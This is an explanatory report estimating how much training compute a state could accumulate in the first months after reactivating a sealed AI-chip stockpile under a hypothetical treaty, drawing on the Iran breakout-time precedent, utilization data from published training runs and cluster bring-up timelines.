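# How much training compute a state could accumulate in the first months after breaking out of a chip stockpile

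## What does it mean to break out of a chip stockpile?

Companies train AI models by running thousands of specialised processors, known as AI chips, together for weeks or months. The chips adjust a model's internal numbers until the model fits a very large body of text and other data. Some researchers want governments to agree to limit this training, or to halt it for years, because they fear systems that people could no longer control. Any such agreement has to settle what happens to existing chips. One option is to leave them in their owners' territory, switched off and under seal, with inspectors checking the seals. An owner could still break the seals and put the chips back to work. How much training it could do in the first months determines how long other governments have to notice and respond.

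### Why agreements count chips

Training is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, explains that an agreement can set its limits in either unit. An agreement that sets such limits must also specify which types of chip to track.

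Models improve mainly because developers spend more compute on them and find better methods. Inspectors can count chips more easily than methods, because chips are physical, expensive and specialised, and a leading model takes thousands of them. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty built around chips. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The draft caps the FLOP in any one training run and also restricts research into better methods, since better methods would slowly weaken a cap on compute alone.

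Chips differ in speed, so a treaty needs a common unit. The draft uses the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1e15 (a one followed by fifteen zeros). A chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips. Scher and colleagues accept that these also affect training, but think they matter less than speed.

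### Destroying, sealing and supervising

Under the bluntest deal, each side destroys a fraction of its chips once AI reaches an agreed level of capability. Supporters favour this because it is easy to check that a chip has been destroyed, but hard to prove that a working chip has done nothing forbidden. They concede that a well-run broader deal would probably be better, since even old chips can do useful civilian work or safety research. Destruction also requires each side to have a good estimate of how many chips the other owns.

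Article V of MIRI's draft treaty would gather the vast majority of AI chips, including every linked group faster than 16 H100-equivalents, into monitored sites. According to the notes on that article on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Inspectors would watch what the chips do, or confirm that they are powered off if no use of them is safe. Gathering the chips would also make it easier to destroy them later if a government persisted in breaking the treaty.

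The draft combines supervised use with switching chips off, depending on how well inspectors can distinguish kinds of computation. Under supervised use, a data centre could keep running old models for customers. According to an estimate in the notes, another two to five years of work would produce on-chip controls good enough to make physical concentration unnecessary. Until then, inspectors need to be near the machines.

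Confirming that chips are off is much simpler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to do it, both of which leave the hardware intact. The operator can cut a whole data centre off from its main and backup power, and outsiders can check this from its electricity draw and perhaps from thermal images, if they know what generators are on site. Or the operator can unplug only the AI chips and let inspectors or cameras confirm it, so any ordinary computing in the same building can continue.

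A stockpile is a set of AI chips that remain in the owner's territory but are switched off and sealed under inspection, as an agreement requires. Breakout means using those chips again, openly or in secret, either in breach of the agreement or after leaving it. Month zero is when the owner breaks the seals.

Scher and colleagues raise an objection to their own plan. If the chips survive, a country that breaks the agreement might move fast and leave others little time to stop it, whereas rebuilding from nothing might take a decade or more. They answer that strong verification, backed by governments willing to enforce it, would be enough. They do not say how many months a country would need with the surviving chips, so it is difficult to judge whether enforcement could arrive in time.

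All of this is still hypothetical. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and as of early October 2026 no government has announced an agreement that puts AI chips under seal.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

The talks over Iran's nuclear programme popularised the idea of measuring an agreement by how long it would take to escape it. Breakout time was the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium contains very little uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Gas centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power reactors typically run on fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons use about 90%.

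American officials were using breakout time as a measure well before there was a deal with Iran. In April 2014 Secretary of State John Kerry told a Senate committee that Iran was about two months from breakout, according to The Iran Primer's *Kerry: Talks Aim to Extend Breakout Window*. Asked whether the negotiators wanted a year, he did not commit to that but said six to twelve months would be a significant gain. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, published in April 2015 when the outline of the deal was settled, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and set an official target of lengthening it to at least one year, for at least ten years.

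The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) set physical limits meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. It held Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type at its Natanz plant for ten years, and to 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67% for fifteen. Iran did not have to scrap its surplus centrifuges, which went into storage under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. By the White House's figures, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and would keep 6,104, so nearly 13,000 were to sit intact inside the country, available only as spares. These stored centrifuges are the closest precedent for a chip stockpile.

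Jon Wolfsthal, who served on President Obama's National Security Council, later wrote that the goal of a one-year breakout time was to leave enough time for an international response. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes him, along with a State Department official who called breakout time a useful way to put numbers on negotiating goals and "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". So the figure was partly a technical estimate and partly a measure used in the political debate in Washington.

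It did not last. President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States would stop taking part, and from July 2019 the IAEA found Iran exceeding the limits. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) reported that estimates had fallen to between three and six months by June 2020. In May 2025, shortly before Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the time at "probably less than one week". Iran took many of the early steps openly and told the inspectors in advance, apparently to gain leverage over sanctions, and nothing in those years resembled a sudden dash. American officials also concluded that a return to the limits would no longer restore the full year, because Iran had learned from running better centrifuges. An agreement on chips would face the same difficulty,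 because taking chips out of service would not remove what a state had learned about training methods.

### A pause designed around breakout time

In September 2026, ahead of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, one advocate of an AI pause proposed copying the Iranian design. Negotiators would first decide which capabilities are gravely dangerous, such as AI that can do AI research without human help or that enables attacks with engineered viruses. They would then set the permitted level low enough that a skilled and well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach those capabilities.

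The three-year target includes a margin for error. Uranium enrichment proceeds at a steady rate, but a better AI model helps its makers build the next one, so the last stretch of AI development may go faster and is harder to predict. The advocate wants to be confident that the actual time is at least one year, because slow-moving institutions need that long to react, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. The advocate admits that any such number is somewhat arbitrary.

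The breakout time depends on how capable the permitted models are and how many chips anyone may hold. If one limit is looser, the other must be tighter. Under the plan, the overseers can also change the limits later, such as when someone publishes a more efficient training method. The same advocate thinks AI research without human help may be only one or two years away at the current pace, so a buffer of two to three years would require reducing current AI capabilities, probably by deleting the strongest existing models.

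This version of breakout time includes both the time needed to accumulate compute and the months or years researchers need to find out how to use it. A sealed stockpile directly affects only the time needed to accumulate compute. If the stockpile could supply the compute for a leading model within half a year, the rest of a three-year buffer would have to come from the state's lack of knowledge, which is much harder to inspect.

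### Where the comparison with Iran changes

A sealed chip stockpile is more like a set of idle centrifuges than a stock of enriched uranium, although writers on AI governance often compare chips to enriched uranium because both are scarce, hard to make and possible for states to track. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association, which is why Iran's stock of it shortened estimates of the country's breakout time so much. A chip that has been sealed for five years has done none of the computation for a training run. It can start only once it has power, cooling, connections to other chips and working software, and from then on it adds FLOP at a roughly constant rate.

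The closest equivalent in AI to partly enriched uranium, if there is one, is an existing model. A state that still has a strong model after its chips are sealed can continue training from it after breakout instead of starting over.

Chip breakout also lacks a fixed threshold like the one used for uranium. The IAEA uses a standard quantity of 25 kg of highly enriched uranium per bomb, and although skilled weapon-makers can manage with less, that figure doesn't change from year to year. Nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and the amount falls as methods improve.

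A single breakout time therefore means little for a chip stockpile without a compute target, and people will disagree about the target. The state's accumulated compute at the end of each month after month zero is more useful, because readers can compare those totals with their own targets.

Two weaknesses of the Iranian measure also apply to chip stockpiles. First, it covered only the production of fissile material, although American officials thought the other steps towards a weapon would take about a year and could partly overlap with it. Similarly, a state with enough FLOP still needs data, engineers and some tolerance for failed runs to produce a working model. Second, the one-year figure assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but the US government long thought covert ones more likely, according to the Congressional Research Service. A state could likewise use undeclared chips,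 which nobody ever counted or sealed. The notes at If Anyone Builds It suggest that intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection is uncertain at 1,000 and likely to be difficult below 100.

### A base case

No published model seems to trace the whole path from broken seals to a finished training run, so this report uses a simple illustrative case. Its values are round assumptions and are not meant to describe any particular country.

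Take a chip of one H100-equivalent, with a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP per second. Real training jobs never reach the peak, because chips wait for data or for one another, and sometimes they break. The share of peak speed that ends up as useful training work is the utilization, and the base case sets it at 40%. A 30-day month has about 2.6 million seconds, so each running chip delivers

1e15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 1e21 FLOP per month.

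The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The notes to MIRI's Article V find that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to do 1e22 FLOP, assuming 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. Under the base case, the same chips need two to three weeks.

The chips do not all start at month zero. Everything between breaking the seals and running a stable training job (power, cooling, installation, cabling, testing, software) counts as bring-up. In the base case nothing runs during the first month. Over the following four months the number of running chips climbs in a straight line from zero to the whole stockpile, and from the end of month five every chip runs. For a stockpile of N chips, the compute accumulated by the end of month t is

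- N × 1e21 × (t − 1)² / 8, for t between one and five;
- N × 1e21 × (t − 3), from month five onwards.

The second line shows that once bring-up is over, the state is three months behind where it would be if every chip had started at once. With an illustrative stockpile of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the state accumulates 5e25 FLOP after three months, 2e26 after five and 9e26 after twelve, so the first three months provide less than 6% of the first year's compute. Slow bring-up adds at most three months of warning, and a state that prepared in advance could shorten that delay. If a target takes twelve months to reach, the other nine months are computing time, which depends on the size of the stockpile and of the target.

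The formula can also give the smallest sufficient stockpile, which is the fewest chips that reach a compute target by a given deadline. For a deadline of twelve months, that is the target divided by 9e21. A natural first target is frontier compute, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models known at the time. If better methods later halve the compute needed for the same capability, an algorithmic efficiency gain of two, the smallest sufficient stockpile also halves.

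## How is a number of chips converted into training FLOP per month?

The base case credits each running chip with about 1e21 FLOP a month, and every total built on that figure rises and falls with it. Once bring-up is over, a stockpile's steady monthly compute is

N × w × P × u × T

where

- N is the number of chips, in H100-equivalents;
- w is the share of them that still work, since some may fail during years in storage;
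- P is the peak speed of one H100-equivalent, 1e15 FLOP per second;
- u is the utilization;
- T is the number of seconds in a month, 2.592 million for 30 days.

A stockpile of 100,000 working H100-equivalents has a combined peak of 1e20 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, it performs 4e19 useful FLOP per second, or about 1e26 per month.

The formula multiplies its terms, so 10% fewer working chips means 10% less compute. Inspectors can count the chips (N) before any breakout, and the manufacturer's data sheet lists each chip's peak performance (P). Utilization depends on how well the state's engineers run the machines, and outsiders would have to guess it from others' training runs.

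Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 405B provides a rough check on the base-case rate. Training it took about 3.8e25 FLOP on up to 16,384 H100s. At the base-case rate, that many chips deliver 1.7e25 FLOP a month and would have finished the run in about 67 days. The run actually lasted several months, so the base-case rate is, if anything, a little high.

### Sixteen H100s and two number formats

The notes to MIRI's draft treaty justify its line of 16 H100-equivalents by working out how long a hidden group of that size would need to reach two thresholds. The first is 1e22 FLOP, where training starts to need oversight. The second is 1e24, the most the draft allows. At the notes' 50% utilization and an H100's 8-bit peak of 1.98e15 FLOP per second, sixteen chips do

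16 × 1.98e15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6e16 FLOP per second,

which reaches 1e22 in 7.3 days and 1e24 in two years, matching the notes. With the base-case values the same sixteen chips need 18 days and five years. The difference is a factor of 2.5, of which 1.25 comes from utilization and the other 2 from the number format.

The 8-bit format takes half the memory of the 16-bit one and rounds more coarsely. In either format, a training run takes roughly six FLOP per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. An H100 is twice as fast in 8 bits, so in theory using that format should halve the time a run takes.

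In practice, training in 8 bits instead of 16 saves much less. NVIDIA's engineers timed the same models in both formats in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). On 256 of the company's newer GB200 chips, DeepSeek-V3 trained at 857 trillion useful FLOP per second per chip in 16 bits and 1,048 trillion in 8 bits, a gain of 22%. Qwen3-235B gained about as much. The shorter format speeds up the big matrix multiplications, but then something else limits the chip's speed. On the GB200, the limit was the ordinary processor (CPU), which could not send the AI chip new tasks fast enough.

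This makes the treaty example look generous. It assumes half of an H100's 8-bit peak, which equals the chip's full 16-bit peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second. NVIDIA's engineers achieved 368 trillion per H100 when training DeepSeek-V3 in 8 bits on 1,024 chips. At that speed, sixteen chips need about 20 days to reach 1e22 FLOP and more than five years to reach 1e24. Sixteen chips would lose less time to communication than 1,024 would, and according to the notes, their values are optimistic. Someone setting a legal limit also has good reason to overstate what a cheat could do. But anyone who used the same values to estimate a national breakout would get 2.5 times the base-case compute.

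To be safe, utilization should be multiplied by the same peak it was measured against. If an analyst multiplies a 40% utilization measured against the 16-bit peak by the 8-bit peak, the estimate for 100,000 chips is 2e26 FLOP a month, double the correct figure. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing by the 16-bit peak even when a run uses 8-bit arithmetic. All the percentages of peak below follow that convention.

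H100-equivalents can also mislead because they ignore memory and chip-to-chip links. An Nvidia B300 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents by peak speed, but Nvidia's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 3.4 times as fast per chip on GB300 systems, which use the same generation of chip, as on H100s. They used 256 of the newer chips and 1,024 H100s, which favours the newer chips. Even so, a stockpile of recent chips could probably train more than expected from its H100-equivalent count, and a stockpile of fast chips with little memory could train less.

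### Where the rest of the peak goes

Utilization has three parts, and it helps to estimate them separately:

u = MFU × effective training time × share of chips in use

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of operations the model strictly requires divided by the number the chips could perform at peak, measured while the run is going. Effective training time is the share of wall-clock time during which the run makes progress. The last term accounts for chips that engineers hold back as spares.

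MFU is well below 100% mainly because no single chip can hold a large model. Engineers split the model across many chips, which must exchange results several times in every training step and often wait for one another. *MegaScale* (2024) describes how ByteDance trained a model with 175 billion parameters. MFU fell from 59.1% on 3,072 chips to 55.2% on 12,288, because each chip processed a smaller share of the same batch of text and so had less arithmetic to do between exchanges.

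Many recent models make this harder because they use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the chips still have to send every token to wherever its experts are stored and bring the results back. NVIDIA's engineers found that, without optimisation, this communication can take up to 60% of training time. In their measurements, matrix multiplication took about 70% of the time for Llama 3 405B, a conventional model, and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3.

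Memory limits account for some of the rest. A chip that runs short of memory can discard intermediate results and recompute them later. Tao and colleagues, a team mostly from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, found that recomputing everything on four B300s cut peak memory use by a quarter and training speed by 21%. The repeated arithmetic keeps the chip busy but doesn't count towards MFU.

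The same team reached an MFU of 30.6% to 40.1% on 16 to 512 B300s, across models of very different sizes. These figures are optimistic because the team chose the best rate it saw for each setup and assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work evenly. With a learned assignment, as in a real model, speed dropped by about 1% in one setup and 9% in another. For Llama 3 405B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 43% on 8,192 H100s, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in a later stage with very long texts. ByteDance's 55% is higher than any of these, but it used chips from the generation before the H100. Those chips do less arithmetic per second, which probably made it easier to keep them supplied with data.

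Data-centre dashboards often show a much higher number under a similar name. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of one company's AI cluster, reports a median "GPU utilization" of 98.4% for training jobs on 17 to 32 machines. This figure appears to be the share of time the chips were doing anything at all. A chip can be busy nearly all the time and still deliver 40% of its peak, so using the dashboard number in the formula would more than double the result.

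### Failures, restarts and spares

In a large training run, the chips must combine their results after each step before any of them can go on, so a single failed chip can stop the whole job. Engineers then have to find the faulty machine, restart from the last saved copy of the model and redo the work done since that save.

Bigger jobs fail more often, and restarting them is slow. According to Meta figures in *TrainMover* (2024), a job on 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, while the 16,000-chip Llama 3 run averaged 2.7 hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds to re-establish communication, and each chip may also have to reload hundreds of gigabytes.

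*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month run on 9,600 chips that lost very little time this way. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), by engineers from Meta and three other organisations, describes training at roughly the scale of the illustrative stockpile.

| Source | Chips | Period | Interruptions | Effective training time |
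|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 54 days of a longer run | 466 | over 90% |
| *MegaScale* | over 10,000 | several weeks | over 100 | over 90% |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | three months | 175 | up to 97% |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* | about 100,000 | not given | "frequent" | 44%, later 80% |

Of Meta's 466 interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Its engineers had to intervene substantially only three times because software handled the rest. Without such software, the losses can be severe. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, mentions a run that took about 57 days when its MFU implied about 25, an effective training time of 44%.

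At around 100,000 chips, good software for restarting the whole job was no longer enough, because each failure stalled the run for ten minutes. If stalls account for all the lost time, failures came about every 18 minutes. Scaling the failure rate in Meta's 16,384-chip run to six times as many chips gives one about every 27 minutes, so failures were about one and a half times as frequent as the number of chips alone would suggest. The engineers then divided the chips into groups that each train a copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out and catches up later while the others continue. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised effective training time to 80%.

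Multiplying Llama 3's 41% MFU by its 90% effective time gives a utilization of about 37%. ByteDance's 2024 figures give about 50%, although the MFU comes from a test and the effective time from a separate production run. The 100,000-chip figures have no published MFU, but with Llama 3's 41% they would give 18% if the chips run in lockstep and 33% if they run in independent groups. So 40% is a reasonable value for a good team with 10,000 or 20,000 chips and somewhat high for a run on 100,000.

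Spare machines hardly change this. Wan and colleagues reserve four for a job on 1,024, which is enough in 99% of cases and uses less than half a percent of the chips. A failed network switch can take out 32 machines at once, but they consider this rare enough to deal with when it happens instead of reserving more machines.

How soon a state could reach this performance is less certain. ByteDance's engineers kept improving their code during training, and by the end MFU had risen 1.25-fold in one run and 1.58-fold in another. If a state reached 40% after a similar improvement, it would have started between 25% and 32%. Its hardware would probably be unreliable as well. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes open language models trained on a cluster that had never been in production, notes that a new cluster is more likely to contain faulty chips and to need maintenance. A cluster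 built from stockpiled chips would be in much the same position.

### Reinforcement learning

All the percentages so far come from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to many problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chips spend much of this stage writing answers, which they do inefficiently because producing one token at a time requires repeatedly fetching data from memory.

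Generating answers takes about 70% of each training step in *RollPacker* (2025) and 70% to 80% of total time in *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025). Some answers are much longer than others, so chips that finish early sit idle until the last answer is done. *TIDE* (2026) puts the resulting waste at 17% to 40% of chip time per step. The waste can be greater when the model uses outside tools such as a search engine, because the chips wait for each reply. In tests for *JigsawRL* (2026), that waiting could exceed half of the running time.

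Adding chips may not speed up training. In *RL in the Wild* (2025), generating the answers for a search task took 492 seconds on 64 chips and 586 seconds on 128. For a maths task, the training stage that follows took 301 seconds on 32 chips and 449 seconds on 128. The extra communication between chips took more time than sharing the work saved. The formula at the start of this section is proportional to N, so it does not hold in these cases.

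These measurements may overstate the waste, because most come from researchers proposing a remedy for it, who had reason to pick workloads where it is large. They also come mostly from small clusters and measure idle time, which can't be converted directly into a share of peak FLOP. As a rough guide, if a run at 40% utilization lost a further 17% to 40% of its chip time, its utilization would fall to between 24% and 33%. A state that needed a lot of reinforcement learning should plan on utilization in the lower half of the pre-training range or below it.

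### One run or all the chips

The formula gives the total for all the chips in the stockpile, but compute targets usually refer to a single model, and no developer uses all its chips on one run. Meta used at most 16,384 of the chips in a 24,000-chip cluster to pre-train Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that larger companies had clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. At the base-case rate, 2,048 chips deliver about 2e24 FLOP a month, or 2% of what 100,000 chips would.

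Much of the remaining chip time goes to experiments. ByteDance's platform handled 778,135 language-model training jobs in three months. Small jobs were by far the most numerous in the SAKURAONE cluster, but large ones used most of the chip time, so experiments need not use up a stockpile's capacity. A government in a hurry could give its main run a larger share of chip time than a company would.

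A state probably couldn't put all its chips on the main training run. Wan and colleagues found that settings which work well in small tests often work poorly at full scale, and that new code has bugs that small tests miss. A state that already had a tested training recipe could skip some of the testing and debugging. If a state put two-thirds of its chips on the main run, as Meta did with its cluster, a stockpile of 100,000 chips would provide about 7e25 FLOP a month for that run. The base case counts all the stockpile's compute towards the target, which favours the state.

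### From 20% to 60%

The table below shows how training FLOP per month varies with utilization when all 100,000 chips are working. The last column counts only days at full strength, after bring-up.

| Utilization | FLOP per chip per month | FLOP per month, 100,000 chips | Days to reach 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2e20 | 5.2e25 | 58 |
| 30% | 7.8e20 | 7.8e25 | 39 |
| 40% | 1.0e21 | 1.0e26 | 29 |
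| 50% | 1.3e21 | 1.3e26 | 23 |
| 60% | 1.6e21 | 1.6e26 | 19 |

The 20% row is close to what 100,000 chips would achieve running in lockstep, with frequent failures and a team that has not yet learned to handle them. Counting downtime, none of the large runs above reached 60%, and reaching 50% took an experienced team on older chips. A state's first big run after a breakout seems more likely to fall between 20% and 40% than higher.

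For other governments, the cautious assumption is a higher figure, because a rival that does better than expected leaves them less time. Assuming 50% instead of 40% shortens the estimated time to reach 1e26 FLOP by about six days, and the time to reach 1e27 FLOP by nearly two months.

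## How quickly could stored chips be brought into use?

A stockpile reaches its full monthly rate of compute only when every chip is running. The base case allows one month before the first chips run and four more to bring the rest into use. Whether that is realistic depends mostly on where the chips have been stored. Inspectors might seal them inside the data centre where they used to run, with its power and cooling still in place, or crews might move them to a locked warehouse.

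News reports about new data centres often combine the times taken by three stages that need to be considered separately here. Construction turns land or an empty building into a hall with power and cooling. Installation lasts from the arrival of the first rack (a cabinet of servers) until crews connect the last one. Engineers then need more time to reach the first full-scale run, a training job that uses the whole cluster and keeps going. Chips sealed in place skip construction and most of installation, while chips in a warehouse skip construction only if a suitable hall is ready.

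### From broken seals to a stable run

| Step | Chips sealed in place | Chips in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Switch on, or inspect and restart if the whole site went dark | Find a hall that has both, or build one |
| Moving and racking | None | Load, transport and place every rack |
| Cabling and network equipment | Reconnect whatever inspectors unplugged | Connect everything again |
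| Testing | Find parts that failed in storage | The same, plus faults from two moves |
| Software | Restore the old setup | Adapt the setup to a new layout |

Most of these steps can overlap. Crews can prepare halls while lorries are on the road, and engineers can test the first racks while others are still arriving. A state that plans its breakout can do some of the work before month zero, such as buying spare parts or rehearsing its training software on any small cluster the agreement allows. Only the full-scale test has to wait for all the chips.

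Chips sealed in place can be restarted faster if the operator has unplugged only the AI servers than if it has cut power to the whole site. When only the servers are unplugged, the cooling system and the rest of the building can keep running, and breakout begins with plugging the servers back in. After a full power cut, engineers must first check electrical and cooling equipment that has stood idle, perhaps for years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI chips and important ordinary computing in separate buildings, because cutting power to a shared building would disrupt both. A state that houses them together could therefore argue for unplugging only the AI servers, which would allow it to restart faster.

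Recent Nvidia systems come as whole racks that the supplier assembles and tests before delivery. *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time* (Tom's Hardware) described an early shipment delivered this way. Crews could also store and return the racks whole. Older servers, with eight chips each, need more cabling on site.

A treaty timetable sketched by Scher and colleagues gives a rough idea of how quickly chips might be moved the other way, into centralised sites. Data centres with over 100,000 H100-equivalents would be centralised and declared within 10 days, and those with over 10,000 within the following 30. The largest sites could probably stay where they are, so the 30-day stage is a better guide to how long moving chips would take. But it is a deadline in a hypothetical treaty, and nobody has tried to meet it.

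### What new clusters took

There seems to be no public record of anyone restarting a large AI cluster after years under seal, so the evidence comes from new clusters. The best-known fast start is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk wrote in September 2024 that his team had brought 100,000 H100s online in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Lockwood's notes on the cluster cite Nvidia as saying that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

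xAI used a former appliance factory, so it had a building from the start. Most of the other hundred days presumably went on power, cooling and the rest of the fitting-out. For a stockpile whose old halls stand ready, 19 days is the better guide. It is still an optimistic one, since neither company said how many chips the first job used and both had reason to advertise speed. The second 100,000 chips took another 92 days, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a vendor's blog post. That is about 33,000 chips a month at one site.

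Outsiders have followed xAI's next site more closely. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, date the project from 7 March 2025, when the company bought a warehouse in Memphis. By 22 August they counted enough cooling equipment for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and some racks had been installed by July. OpenAI and its partners Oracle and Crusoe took 15 months to reach the same stage. The paper's data also show a lag between when a data centre is ready and when its chips are.

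In January 2026 Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 site had reached a gigawatt, with 550,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks data centres from satellite images and permits, found cooling for only 350 MW and expected the site to reach a gigawatt by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Around the same time xAI said it had begun training its next model, Grok 5, according to *xAI, gigavat ölçekli Colossus 2 süper bilgisayarını hizmete aldı* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. That was ten months after the purchase and about six after the first racks, when most of the planned cluster was probably not yet usable.

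Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated that xAI's site held 1.112 million H100-equivalents in August 2026. xAI had added an average of about 85,000 a month since the first racks in July 2025. Epoch's projection of 1.824 million for early 2027 implies that xAI would add roughly 95,000 to 155,000 a month after August 2026, depending on when in the first quarter the site reaches that total.

In September 2026 Musk promised a much faster pace, according to 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. He said 550,000 chips were already running and that xAI would switch on 220,000 GB300s that weekend, another 220,000 by the end of November and a final 220,000 by the end of December. At 2.3 H100-equivalents per chip, the last two batches alone would add about 340,000 H100-equivalents a month. The site would end the year with about 2.8 million H100-equivalents,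 a million more than Epoch projects for the following quarter. Epoch's figure deserves more weight, given what happened to the January claim.

### Chips that are on but can't yet train

These dates mostly record when chips were switched on. Getting them to train together can take much longer, especially with a new design. A GB200 rack links 72 chips so closely that they work almost as one machine. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on these racks. The copper connections inside them were unreliable even after long testing, and the tools for tracing faults were poor.

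Patel and Nishball expected the software to improve considerably by the end of that year, and it evidently did improve. Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that GB200 and GB300 racks set the fastest times on all seven tests of MLPerf Training 6.0, an industry benchmark, though this is the manufacturer's own account of short, well-prepared runs.

How quickly the chips could be brought into use therefore depends partly on when they went into storage. Chips that had been in use for a year or two would come with software that handles their faults. If the agreement took effect soon after a new generation shipped, nobody would have learned to run some of the racks. Nvidia could also stop helping. In Patel and Nishball's tests on 128 H100s, one year of Nvidia's software updates made the same training job 57% faster.

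Even a mature design needs a period of testing. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, reports that both clusters used to train them went through an initial burn-in, in which new machines are run hard to expose weak ones. Engineers found badly seated cables and machines listed in the wrong order in the communication software. They called the hardware vendors indispensable at this stage, but a state that had just broken an international agreement might not have their help.

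Faulty machines often fail quickly. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on recently introduced AI chips, many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any training had begun, so the team started testing every machine before giving it work. Other faults take longer to find. *Guard* (2026) reports that machines can pass the usual burn-in and communication tests and then slow down only during long training jobs, when chips must keep exchanging results. Operators can find these machines by monitoring real jobs, then remove them and retest them separately, so part of the testing can't happen until training has started.

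Poorly chosen settings can also slow training. Engineers at Nvidia describe a GB200 installation that trained 12% slower than it should have because it ran inside a virtual machine, a software layer that imitates a separate computer. Other slowdowns came from communication settings that didn't suit the network. These faults don't stop a run, so a state in a hurry might start training anyway and fix them later.

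The largest clusters never stop having failures, so bring-up ends when the software recovers from them fast enough for the training run to make progress.

Stored chips may have an advantage over new ones if they ran for months before they were sealed, because their owners would already have replaced many of the weak parts. But none of these teams had to deal with the effects of years in storage, which could include corroded contacts or failed coolant seals. A month from breaking the seals to the first useful training seems long enough for chips sealed in place, unless storage did real damage, but short for a large warehoused stockpile.

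### If no hall is waiting

Building a site from scratch takes far longer than anything in the base case. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest take under two years to go from empty land to operation. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years across the sites Epoch tracks. Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) reports that the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, but the average wait for power is four years.

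When the building already stands, the remaining work takes months. In its timelines of large American sites, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. It sets a later date if cooling or power is missing. Halls that once held the stockpiled chips would already have most of what they need, unless their owners had stripped or reused them.

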